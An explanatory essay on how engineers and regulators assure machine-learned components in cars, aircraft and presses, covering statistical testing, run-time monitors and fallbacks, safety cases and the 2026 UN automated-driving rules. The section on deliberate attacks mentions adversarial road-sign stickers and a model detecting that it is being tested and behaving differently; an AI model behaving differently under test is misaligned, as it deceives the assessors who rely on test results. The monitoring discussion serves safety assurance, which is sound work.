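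Littlewood and Strigini reported in a later note, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Testers were now limited instead by the need to show that the simulator is faithful and that the "oracle", the program or person that marks each answer right or wrong, makes fewer mistakes than the system under test. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed ceiling on what testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, a figure often attributed to them. What testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

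According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but its guidance acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three does not account for anything the developer did before the test. Nobody would put a car on the road without earlier reasons to think it safe. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses those reasons to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then revises the probabilities as test miles accumulate.

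This method requires the assessor to supply a complete probability curve, when they may believe only something like "I am 90 per cent sure it meets the design goal". If the test produces few failures or none, the arbitrary parts of the curve can determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the partial belief, and the calculation uses whichever curve consistent with it gives the least favourable result.

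For a test with no failures, their theorem leads to a short formula. Let p be the failure rate the vehicle must stay below, ε a stricter rate that its designers aimed for, θ the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it, and n the number of clean miles. Because both rates are tiny, the confidence after the test is at least:

θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

In the worst case, a good vehicle is exactly at ε and a bad one is just above p, where failure-free miles do least to distinguish them. The table uses the American death rate for p and an assumed design goal 100 times stricter.

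| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean miles needed for 95 per cent confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 477 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | none |

With a good prior argument, the test can thus be a quarter as long as the rule of three requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of automated vehicles to a feasible amount.

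But in the last row the developer needs no road test, because the assessor already believed the conclusion. One death during the test also raises the distance required by the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. (This assumes that the lowest possible rate is one death in 10^15 miles, which Zhao and colleagues suggest because a tyre can always burst.) The assessor said only that a good vehicle is better than the goal, so the method assumes the worst case, in which a good vehicle is almost perfect and a death is strong evidence of a bad one.

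Zhao and colleagues would take much of the prior confidence from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can build these without machine learning and verify them in the usual way. Confidence in the network itself would have to come from how its developers trained and checked it.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that a good development record gives little support for claims about the next system. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this probability is 92 per cent. To apply that figure to a new network, somebody must first have confirmed that all ten earlier networks achieved the required failure rate and that the new one resembles them. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators'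 plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

Even a generous prior does not make the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours practical to test. If assessors start out 90 per cent confident that a system meets a design goal 100 times stricter than that target, the test must still run for about 86,000 years without a failure.

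### Failures of types nobody has seen

Most learned systems do fail during testing, and the pattern of their failures carries information about the ones to come. Alan Turing devised a way to use such patterns during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Engineers sort the failures into types and count the types that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then:

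rate of failures of unseen types ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) ÷ exposure

If a type of failure occurs at a rate r, the chance that it stays hidden throughout a test of length T is e^(−rT), so on average it adds r × e^(−rT) to the failure rate of unseen types. The chance that it occurs exactly once is rT × e^(−rT), which is T times that contribution. Summing over all types shows that the expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by T, equals the expected failure rate of the types still unseen. This holds for any mixture of common and rare types, so testers don't need to know how many types exist.

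Suppose a test fleet logs 500 failures in a million kilometres. Of these, 460 fall into 25 types, and the other 40 are each the only one of their type. We can estimate that the next million kilometres will bring about 40 failures of types not yet seen. This estimate is uncertain because, by chance, the fleet might have logged 30 one-off failures, or 50.

Now suppose the engineers fix all 65 known types perfectly. The total falls from 500 failures per million kilometres to about 40, all from types that have not yet appeared. Retraining a network may also change these unseen types, for better or worse, and nobody can tell which from the old count.

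More driving and fixing brings the figure down, but perhaps very slowly. If the 40 failures come from 1,000 rare types that each occur once in 25 million kilometres, another million kilometres would remove about 4 per cent of them. Halving them would take 17 million kilometres. Ordinary software can also have many very rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

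The estimate does not measure severity. The next 40 surprises could all be needless stops on an empty street, or one could be a failure to detect a child. An assessor could count only the types that endanger life, but a fleet that performs well may have recorded none. The estimate would then be zero, which nobody should believe, and the assessor would have to return to the rule of three.

The estimate for unseen types of failure also depends on what counts as a type. Two failures of a programmed component are of the same type if they come from the same mistake in the code, but with a network, engineers have to decide whether missing a cyclist in rain and missing a cyclist in sleet are one type or two. If they divide the failures finely enough, every failure is unique, and the estimate for unseen types equals the whole failure rate. That result can be reasonable, because if each fix cures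 only one narrow case, fixing past failures will do little to prevent new ones.

### What the counts assume

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the test. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how an average can hide cases where this assumption fails. They ran a standard object detector on a public set of street images, and it found 65 per cent of the more than 24,000 people in them. That figure looks very precise because the sample is so large. In fog at dawn or dusk, however, the detector found only 5 people out of 22.

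Twenty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate in such fog could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent. But these cases made up less than a thousandth of the total, so they had almost no effect on the average.

Herd and colleagues propose making a separate estimate for each combination of conditions and explicitly measuring how uncertain each estimate is. This shows where evidence is missing, but each combination needs its own evidence. If fog at dawn or dusk makes up one mile in a thousand, a fleet would have to drive 275 billion miles to cover 275 million in such fog.

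Failures also come in clusters, as when low sun blinds a camera for a dozen images in a row. Repeated trips past the same junction are not independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative Bayesian method to tests that may be correlated, and finds that more further testing is needed after consecutive failures than after the same number of scattered ones.

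#### What an update does to the evidence

The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. After a software update, the fleet is running a different system, and strictly speaking its clean exposure goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. The only way they saw to gain confidence in the fix was to run the new version for a long time.

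This is a serious problem for a learned component, since retraining can change all its responses. A company that updates its cars every six weeks would need about 11,000 of them driving day and night, with no deaths, to show that each version's death rate is no higher than the American average. It could keep its evidence valid by leaving the software alone, but then every fault the test had exposed would remain, which no sensible regulator would want.

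Engineers can recover some of the evidence by running a new detector on old recordings and comparing its output with the previous version's. This works less well for a whole vehicle, because a car that brakes earlier changes what happens next and the recording no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after a change as two unknown quantities and let the assessor state how they are related. They suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable first approximation if a separate safety subsystem prevents most accidents and the update does not change it. The old miles then provide some evidence about the updated vehicle, but only because of an argument about its design that mileage cannot establish.

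#### Deliberate attacks

Random testing measures how often a failure happens by chance, which doesn't predict how often it will happen if someone is looking for it. A pattern of stickers that makes a network misread a road sign may never occur in a billion miles of ordinary driving, yet an attacker who has found it can use it every day. Test results are also an unreliable guide to behaviour in use if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently during the test.

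Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume everything stays the same, but still thinks the calculation is worth doing. If a developer's evidence falls short even under that assumption, it cannot be adequate under real conditions. The rule of three is therefore more reliable for rejecting a claim than for accepting one.

### Can a test of deep learning predict anything?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make a more radical objection in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They argue that no test, however large, can show regulators how a deep-learning system will behave in future, and that AI laws that call for such tests make a false promise.

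Their argument starts with crash tests, which American rules require at speeds up to 35 mph. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at that speed should also protect them in a gentler crash. One test can therefore stand in for many untested collisions. They say drug trials similarly rely on biological theory to choose which patients to study. In both cases, a causal theory connects the test to later use, and scientists can correct the theory when a product does harm.

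Deep learning has no such theory. A network picks up any pattern that helps it during training, including accidental ones. For example, some models that answer questions about images learned to answer "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a". Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a set of safe and dangerous requests in which, by chance, every dangerous request contains the word "help". A toy that refuses any request with that word would get full marks, but would still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using it. They conclude that high-risk uses should always have a human in charge, however well the model does in tests, and that low-risk products should carry warnings.

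The argument is convincing for tests that somebody has made up, because a regulator who writes six requests, or six thousand, cannot know which of their features affect the network's response. But random sampling allows a regulator to generalize from a test without a causal theory, just as pollsters can estimate an election result without a theory of why people vote. If the regulator draws 3,000 dangerous requests at random from those that children really make, and the toy refuses them all, the rule of three bounds its failure rate on such requests at one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. A toy that relied on the word "help" would very probably fail, because many of the requests would not contain it. Drug trials provide strong evidence largely because of the same principle, and regulators have approved drugs whose mechanism nobody understood.

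Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that developers adjust their models until they pass. This is a real danger. A toy that fails once in a thousand dangerous requests has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 3,000-request test. If its maker submits 20 equally bad versions, each tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same requests increases the danger, since the maker can train on them.

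But this problem comes from how people run the test, and statisticians know how to deal with it. The regulator can keep the sample secret, draw a new one for each attempt and limit the number of attempts. To allow for 20 attempts, each sample needs about 6,000 requests instead of 3,000. So Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they say that we cannot be certain about deep learning "to any extent".

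Random sampling fails for other reasons, which support their case better than overfitting does. Before a product is on sale, testers have no real use to sample, and a pilot study covers only the people who agreed to take part. Use also changes as people learn what the product can do. Somebody has to judge every answer, which is easy for a refusal and hard for medical advice. Detecting very rare failures would require a sample too large to collect. A theory would help with all of these problems, because an engineer could use it to extend a result to conditions outside the sample. Without one, a test result holds only for the conditions the tester sampled and the failure rates the sample was big enough to detect.

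### From a system target to a network's target

Many targets are modest enough to test, such as the one for the runway-sign reader described earlier. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to turn a target for the aircraft into one for the network. In Pai's version, the network looks for "no entry" signs as an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew before they enter a prohibited area. Because the pilots are still watching for signs, the safety assessment treats a missing warning as a minor failure. The assessment then divides the permitted risk among the parts of the system and allows the sign reader to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

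The camera takes 12 usable images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of them. A failure therefore takes 7 or more misses. If the network misses 10 per cent of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of 7 or more is:

792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5 + smaller terms ≈ 0.00005

That is 1 in 20,000, which is within the target. The network could miss up to about 12.4 per cent and the system would still meet the target, but Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin. A developer would need about 26,400 independent test images to measure the error rate precisely enough, which is quite feasible. A system can therefore meet its safety target even if its network is wrong one time in ten.

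The independence assumption is weak because the 12 images share the same light, dirt and rain. In the worst case, the network finds some signs in all 12 images and misses the others in all 12. It could then meet the 10 per cent requirement exactly and miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the rate the target allows.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements but not for verifying them. This distinction is sound only if the developer also tests the whole sequence against the original target. By the rule of three, that would take 15,000 approaches to a sign, in representative conditions, without a missed warning. The test is large, but airliners routinely taxi past signs, and the system can run silently while the pilots taxi as usual.

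A goal-setting law gives a firm good reason to run such a test where possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that numbers matter for showing that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a phrase close to the wording of the 1974 Act. A firm that could measure its software's reliability but only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, accepts that measurement is not always practical.

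Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 1993 that when a reliability target is too strict to verify by testing, engineers should design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidance of the time already took this approach. It limited the reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software to one failure in 10,000 demands, which 30,000 failure-free trials can support, and relied on separate safety mechanisms to meet the rest of the target.

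## Limiting what a wrong output can do

One way to keep a system safe when its learned component fails in ways nobody has listed is to have something simpler watch for danger and take over. Aviation engineers now call this run-time assurance. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture. A later paper applied it to aircraft and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

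### The monitor and the fallback

The American standards body ASTM set out the arrangement for uncrewed aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. It has five parts:

- The complex function does the normal work. It may be a neural network, or any other component that nobody developed to aviation standards.
- The input manager checks incoming data, and would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees.
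- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits.
- The switch passes on commands from one source at a time.
- The recovery function takes over when the monitor tells the switch to change source, and keeps the aircraft safe.

The US Air Force uses a system of this kind on its F-16s to keep them from hitting the ground. The complex function is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The monitor leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then an autopilot pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. The designers did not need to list the ways a pilot can fail, because the monitor responds to the approaching ground regardless of the cause.

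ASTM distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, the monitor and switch take half a second, and the recovery slows the descent by 40 metres per second every second. The height lost is:

100 × 0.5 + 100² ÷ (2 × 40) = 175 metres

The monitor must therefore act somewhat above 175 metres. A threshold of 1,000 metres would be safer, but it would stop the pilot from flying low, so the designer also has to set an acceptable rate of false alarms.

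The monitor can be simple because its task is easier than the pilot's. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that predicting whether the aircraft will stay safe for the next few moments is far less complex than flying a planned route.

The monitor and recovery function protect the aircraft only where the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it. The F-16's monitor would be little use over terrain missing from its map, and its recovery would fail if the aircraft were too slow to climb. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers must close such gaps or forbid flight in those conditions. Designers can do without a list of failure modes, but they still need to know the operating conditions in detail.

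### Splitting a requirement between components

The guard has to meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical split for a Level A function, with the guard at Level A and the complex function at Level C. This split could allow a neural network, which aviation currently limits to Level C, to help perform a Level A function without meeting Level A itself.

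The monitor must detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think designers could meet the second requirement by isolating the monitor, but doubt they could meet the first. The network must also reach Level C, so even this arrangement does not permit arbitrary failures.

Carmakers can make a similar split under ISO 26262, which calls it decomposition. They may replace one requirement at ASIL D with two at ASIL B, or with one at C and one at A. They may also keep ASIL D for one component and apply only ordinary quality management to the other. If levels A to D count as 1 to 4 and quality management as 0, the two parts of every permitted split add up to the original level.

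The two components must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself. If a carmaker develops a learned pedestrian detector under quality management and a conventional monitor to ASIL D, the monitor must be able to make the car brake for a pedestrian even when the detector misses the pedestrian. Engineers who could write such a monitor would have little need for the learned detector in this task.

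### What the multiplication assumes

Suppose that the hand detector on a power press makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and that a monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the rate of harm is:

10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7 per hour

That is one injury in 10 million hours. Now suppose that the monitor is blind to 5 per cent of the detector's errors and still catches all but one in 1,000 of the rest:

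10^-4 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 10^-3) ≈ 5.1 × 10^-6 per hour

The rate is about 50 times worse, as it was when power surges could weld both of the press's guard switches at once. A company running 1,000 presses for 2,000 hours a year would expect ten injuries a year instead of one every five years. Making the monitor perfect on the other 95 per cent of errors would barely help, because nearly all the remaining harm comes from the overlap. The monitor is still well worth having because it prevents about 95 per cent of the injuries, though this is less than the 99.9 per cent calculated by simple multiplication.

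The detector and the monitor are likely to fail on the same inputs when they share a sensor. If glare washes out the camera image, neither can detect the hand. Shared training data has a similar effect, because a monitor trained on the same photographs as the detector will have had just as few examples of oily gloves to learn from.

Separate sensors and data reduce the overlap between two detectors' misses but may not remove it, because some scenes are hard for any detector. Suppose that two teams build detectors separately, that 1 per cent of images are hard, and that each detector misses half of the hard images and none of the others. Each then misses 1 image in 200, and multiplying these rates gives an expected 1 image in 40,000 that both miss. But if their misses on the hard images are unrelated, both miss a quarter of those images, or 1 image in 400 overall, which is 100 times the expected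 rate.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov argue in *Mitigating potential deviations* that this correlation is the key factor in how much a second, different component helps. Their example is the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems of the same design as the primary ones failed in the same way. *GURU* (2026) describes similar trouble with digital controls in nuclear plants, citing operating experience in which the main common-cause concern was software faults shared by every identical copy.

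Testing the monitor on naturally occurring errors takes as long as testing the whole press. By the rule of three, the monitor must catch 3,000 errors in a row to show that it misses no more than one in 1,000. The detector makes one error in 10,000 hours, so collecting 3,000 would take 30 million hours, the same time needed to test the guarded press against its target of one injury in 10 million hours. Engineers can save time by provoking errors, but then they must show that the provoked errors resemble the natural ones. A physical argument may be stronger. A light curtain does not use the camera or its training data, so an oily glove that confuses the network will still interrupt the beam.

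### Where a simple guard works

The method works best when engineers can define the safe limits using quantities they can measure without the network, and when the system can always reach a safe state.

| System | What the monitor must establish | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power press | Whether anything has interrupted the light curtain | Stop the press |
| Drone confined to a field | Its position and speed | Turn back or land |
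| F-16 near the ground | Its height, its path and the terrain ahead | Pull up |
| Car in a city | Whether a person is in its path or about to enter it | Brake, or pull over |

The car is the difficult case, because recognizing a person in a scene is the task that needed learning. Conventional software can brake for any large enough solid object that radar or a laser scanner detects in the lane, without identifying it. But the car could not get down a busy street if it also stopped for every object beside the road, and this kind of check cannot predict which people on the pavement are about to step off it.

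Stopping is also less safe for a car than for a press. A car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. Pulling over has risks too. In 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian while trying to pull over. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback must keep it flying.

Yang and Wang describe three kinds of fallback: a controlled stop, switching to a backup controller, and continuing more cautiously, for example at a lower speed. Their monitor for a simulated car raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, or one needless intervention in every 28 drives.

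### How well monitors recognise a network's errors

When a physical limit is not enough, the monitor has to assess whether the network is likely to be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into three types by what they check, using the example of a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The first type checks that the aircraft is within its declared operating conditions. The second detects images unlike the training data. The third detects signs that the network itself is failing, such as a detected object that suddenly disappears.

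Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) scores the remaining hazard by comparing the monitored system with a network that makes no errors. In the runway experiment, this score fell 37 per cent, from 0.202 without a monitor to 0.127 with two monitors, but the monitors also raised many false alarms.

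*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) shows that a test for unfamiliar images may add little. A standard detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of photographs. The researchers then used various monitors to reject photographs as unsafe, and measured the share of people found in the rest. Three established methods for spotting unfamiliar images raised that share only to about 65 per cent. This is expected, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training data and the detector was missing people in familiar kinds of scene.

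Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and it raised the share to 84.5 per cent. This is a real improvement, but the detector still missed about 15 per cent of the people in photographs that the monitor accepted. The researchers had set the monitors to raise false alarms on 5 per cent of safe images. If a car's camera took ten images a second, there would be a false alarm about every two seconds unless the car combined evidence from several images.

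The new monitor did much worse on unusual kinds of image, such as sketches, paintings and tattoos, averaging 34.2 per cent. Most of these have little to do with driving. In the more relevant test, which used rain, snow and fog, it reached 71.4 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent for the established methods.

Results from real robots are weaker still. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compared three monitors on robots run by four learned controllers. On average, the monitors ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

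A monitor also has to detect failures in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an alarm is ineffective once a safe response is no longer possible, and recommends giving every monitored condition a deadline. In the earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian at 30 mph, there were about 1.3 seconds to spare. A monitor that watches one second of images before deciding that the detector has failed would use most of that time.

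### Trusting the guard instead of the network

Bloomfield and Rushby, computer scientists who have long worked on critical systems, still think that assurance should rest on guards. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they cannot have for a learned one. They would therefore place as little trust in it as possible and guard it with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI" and ask policy makers to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, especially in high-risk uses.

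This approach is useful for components that change often, because retraining a network can invalidate the evidence from its earlier tests but not the evidence about a light curtain or a terrain monitor. ASTM's aims include letting developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

The main objection is that the guard may have the same problem as the network. Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, and that a monitor for surprises is hard to specify. If the monitor has to make decisions under uncertainty, it may be at least as hard to assure as the network. The National Academies add that most robotics problems are too complex for the mathematical methods that put guardrails on learned controllers. People are not a dependable substitute either, because their monitoring breaks down as tasks become more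 complex and they have more robots to watch.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. They say a guard for perception may itself need AI, in which case it should be different in kind from the component it checks. That is sensible, but the assessor must then estimate how often two learned components will fail together, which is harder than assessing a light curtain.

The network's quality still matters even with a good guard. A car that stops safely whenever its detector fails is tolerable if that happens once a year but useless if it happens every mile, and each stop carries some risk. ASTM tells designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design.

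Bloomfield and Rushby's case is strongest for machines like the press and the F-16, where the danger is physical and a conventional guard can measure it. In a city, such a guard can keep a car within a speed limit and make it brake for a solid object in its lane, but it cannot recognise a child between parked cars who is about to run out. For that danger, the assessor must still rely on evidence about the learned component.

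## Judging the safety case for a driverless vehicle

The developer of a driverless taxi may have a hazard analysis, training records, test results and a guard that brakes for solid objects. The safety case combines these into an argument that the taxi is safe enough to carry the public, and the assessor decides whether that argument is sound.

British regulators made safety cases routine in high-hazard industries. After a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and regulations required this from 1992. Road-vehicle regulators have turned to them more recently. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering firm advising the British government on low-speed automated vehicles, recommended safety case reports over prescriptive approval because the technology was changing quickly and had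 no standard method of assurance. Without a standard method, safety cases are also harder to assess, because assessors have little to compare a developer's own method with.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of element in a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the taxi stops for pedestrians". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a report of 400 successful stops on a test track. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, in this case why stopping on the track should predict stopping in town. Developers break the main claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each.

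Suppose a company wants to run taxis in part of one city, at up to 40 mph and never in snow. Its main claim is that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk there. A much simplified case might rest on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The taxi controls every hazard on the list | Each hazard has a safeguard that works | Hazard analysis, test results, trials of the guard |
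| The search for hazards was good enough | Different methods have searched the operating conditions and now find almost nothing new | Search records, dates of discoveries, coverage figures |
| The taxi stays within its operating conditions | It recognises snow, floods and closed roads, and stops safely | Trials at the edge of those conditions |
| The company will correct what it missed | Staff review incidents and can withdraw the taxis | Reporting procedures, drills, past corrections |

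The claim about the search covers every failure that nobody listed. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases rely on known failure modes and treat the evidence as complete once analysts have examined all the hazards. The taxi company cannot list its network's failure modes, so it must argue indirectly, from how it searched for them and what it found.

The Good–Turing estimate, which uses one-off failures to predict failures of unseen types, can help. Suppose that in two million test miles the taxis had six types of dangerous event exactly once each. Unseen types should then cause about three dangerous events per million miles. If one in 50 such events would kill or seriously injure somebody, the unseen types add:

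3 ÷ 50 = 0.06 per million miles, or 60 per billion

That is below the British average of about 90 for all drivers and all causes. If one in 20 would do so, the figure is 150. So the argument depends heavily on a count of only six events and on a severity figure that the company may have taken from a handful of near misses. A careful assessor would spend more time on these two numbers than on the rest of the table.

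### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, adopted rules on 24 June 2026 that make the safety case central to approving automated vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with largely the same technical content, because countries belong to two different treaties.

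UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. An authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and other members that apply the regulation recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, global technical regulations are non-binding templates, and each country decides whether and how to put them into its own law.

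As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not in force, so no country applies it. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July. It becomes law six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object, and any member can decline to apply it. UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty notice contradicts this for Regulation 185. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals. China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on the global text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

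#### What a manufacturer must show

The rules cover vehicles that can perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties in the draft global text.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning its procedures for controlling risk from development to the end of the vehicle's life. Auditors, some from outside the company, periodically check that it follows them. The manufacturer must also describe the driving system's operating conditions, such as road types, speed limits, weather and light, and write a safety case for its use in those conditions.

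The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulator is credible and explain its limitations. For example, it might stage the same pedestrian crossing on a track and in the simulator, and compare where the vehicle stops. Matching results are good evidence that the simulator models braking accurately, but its results for driving in low sun could still be wrong if it renders glare poorly. The authority can audit the evidence, ask for demonstrations or require more tests.

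After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report serious events to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety-related data.

The driving requirements are general. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Another is that the system must detect and respond to whatever matters to the driving task. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

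#### Unreasonable risk and reasonable coverage

The draft requires the system to be "free from unreasonable safety risks" (quoted in Consumer Reports, 2026) and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither requirement includes a numerical threshold. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that the car industry generally defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and that courts will re-examine the manufacturer's reasoning if somebody sues.

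The wording in Regulation 185 that matters most for unlisted failures concerns test coverage. According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an authority may accept a safety case as robust only if the testing gives "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the limits of the vehicle's intended use. The manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation, and must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which it judged coverage to be reasonable.

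The manufacturer thus has to gather evidence only about what is foreseeable, but the duty not to cause a collision is not worded with that limit. A manufacturer could satisfy the authority and still break the driving requirement in conditions that nobody foresaw. The authority has to decide how thoroughly the manufacturer should have searched for such conditions.

The same tests can look thorough or sparse depending on the metric the manufacturer chooses. For example, the street scenes described earlier have ten attributes with five values each, and a developer could run 50 well-chosen tests that include every pair of values.

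| What the developer counts | Number of cases | Share that 50 tests cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single values, such as "rain" | 50 | 100 per cent |
| Pairs, such as "rain at night" | 1,125 | 100 per cent |
| Triples, such as "rain at night with dark clothing" | 15,000 | At most 40 per cent |
| Complete scenes | About 9.8 million | 0.0005 per cent |

All four figures describe the same evidence. An assessor should therefore ask why the developer expects failures to depend on pairs of conditions, and whether the failures found so far support that expectation.

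Road miles count as evidence under the regulation, though a large total doesn't establish coverage by itself. The paragraphs Foretellix quotes require authorities to judge the combined results of virtual, track and real-world testing, so the company goes too far when it says that miles driven are not evidence. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and has an interest in a strict reading.

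#### Problems already on the list

Regulators have begun a second phase of work before the first has taken effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain reported in autumn 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions matched no requirement. An assessor could therefore have no stated way to check whether a manufacturer has met a requirement.

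The definition of a basic term such as "road user" can affect which hazards people look for. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the new definition would require vehicles to respond to insects. The experts put off the decision.

Japan was concerned that when a single AI model handles the entire driving task, it is hard to see how the model makes decisions, reproduce its behaviour and find causes after an accident. It proposed identifying the issues first and then considering requirements specific to these systems. In the taxi's safety case, this design would also weaken the claim about listed hazards, because there would be no separate pedestrian detector to test.

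### Regulation 157 prescribed more

The UN had already regulated one kind of automated driving in detail. UN Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems. At first it allowed them only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Later amendments allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

The regulation puts some of its goals into formulas. If a slower car cuts into the lane, the system must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is longer than:

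(difference in speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²)) + 0.35 seconds

For a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h behind a car doing 30 km/h, the speed difference is 8.3 metres per second and the limit is a time to collision of about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulation also sets a minimum following distance, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres.

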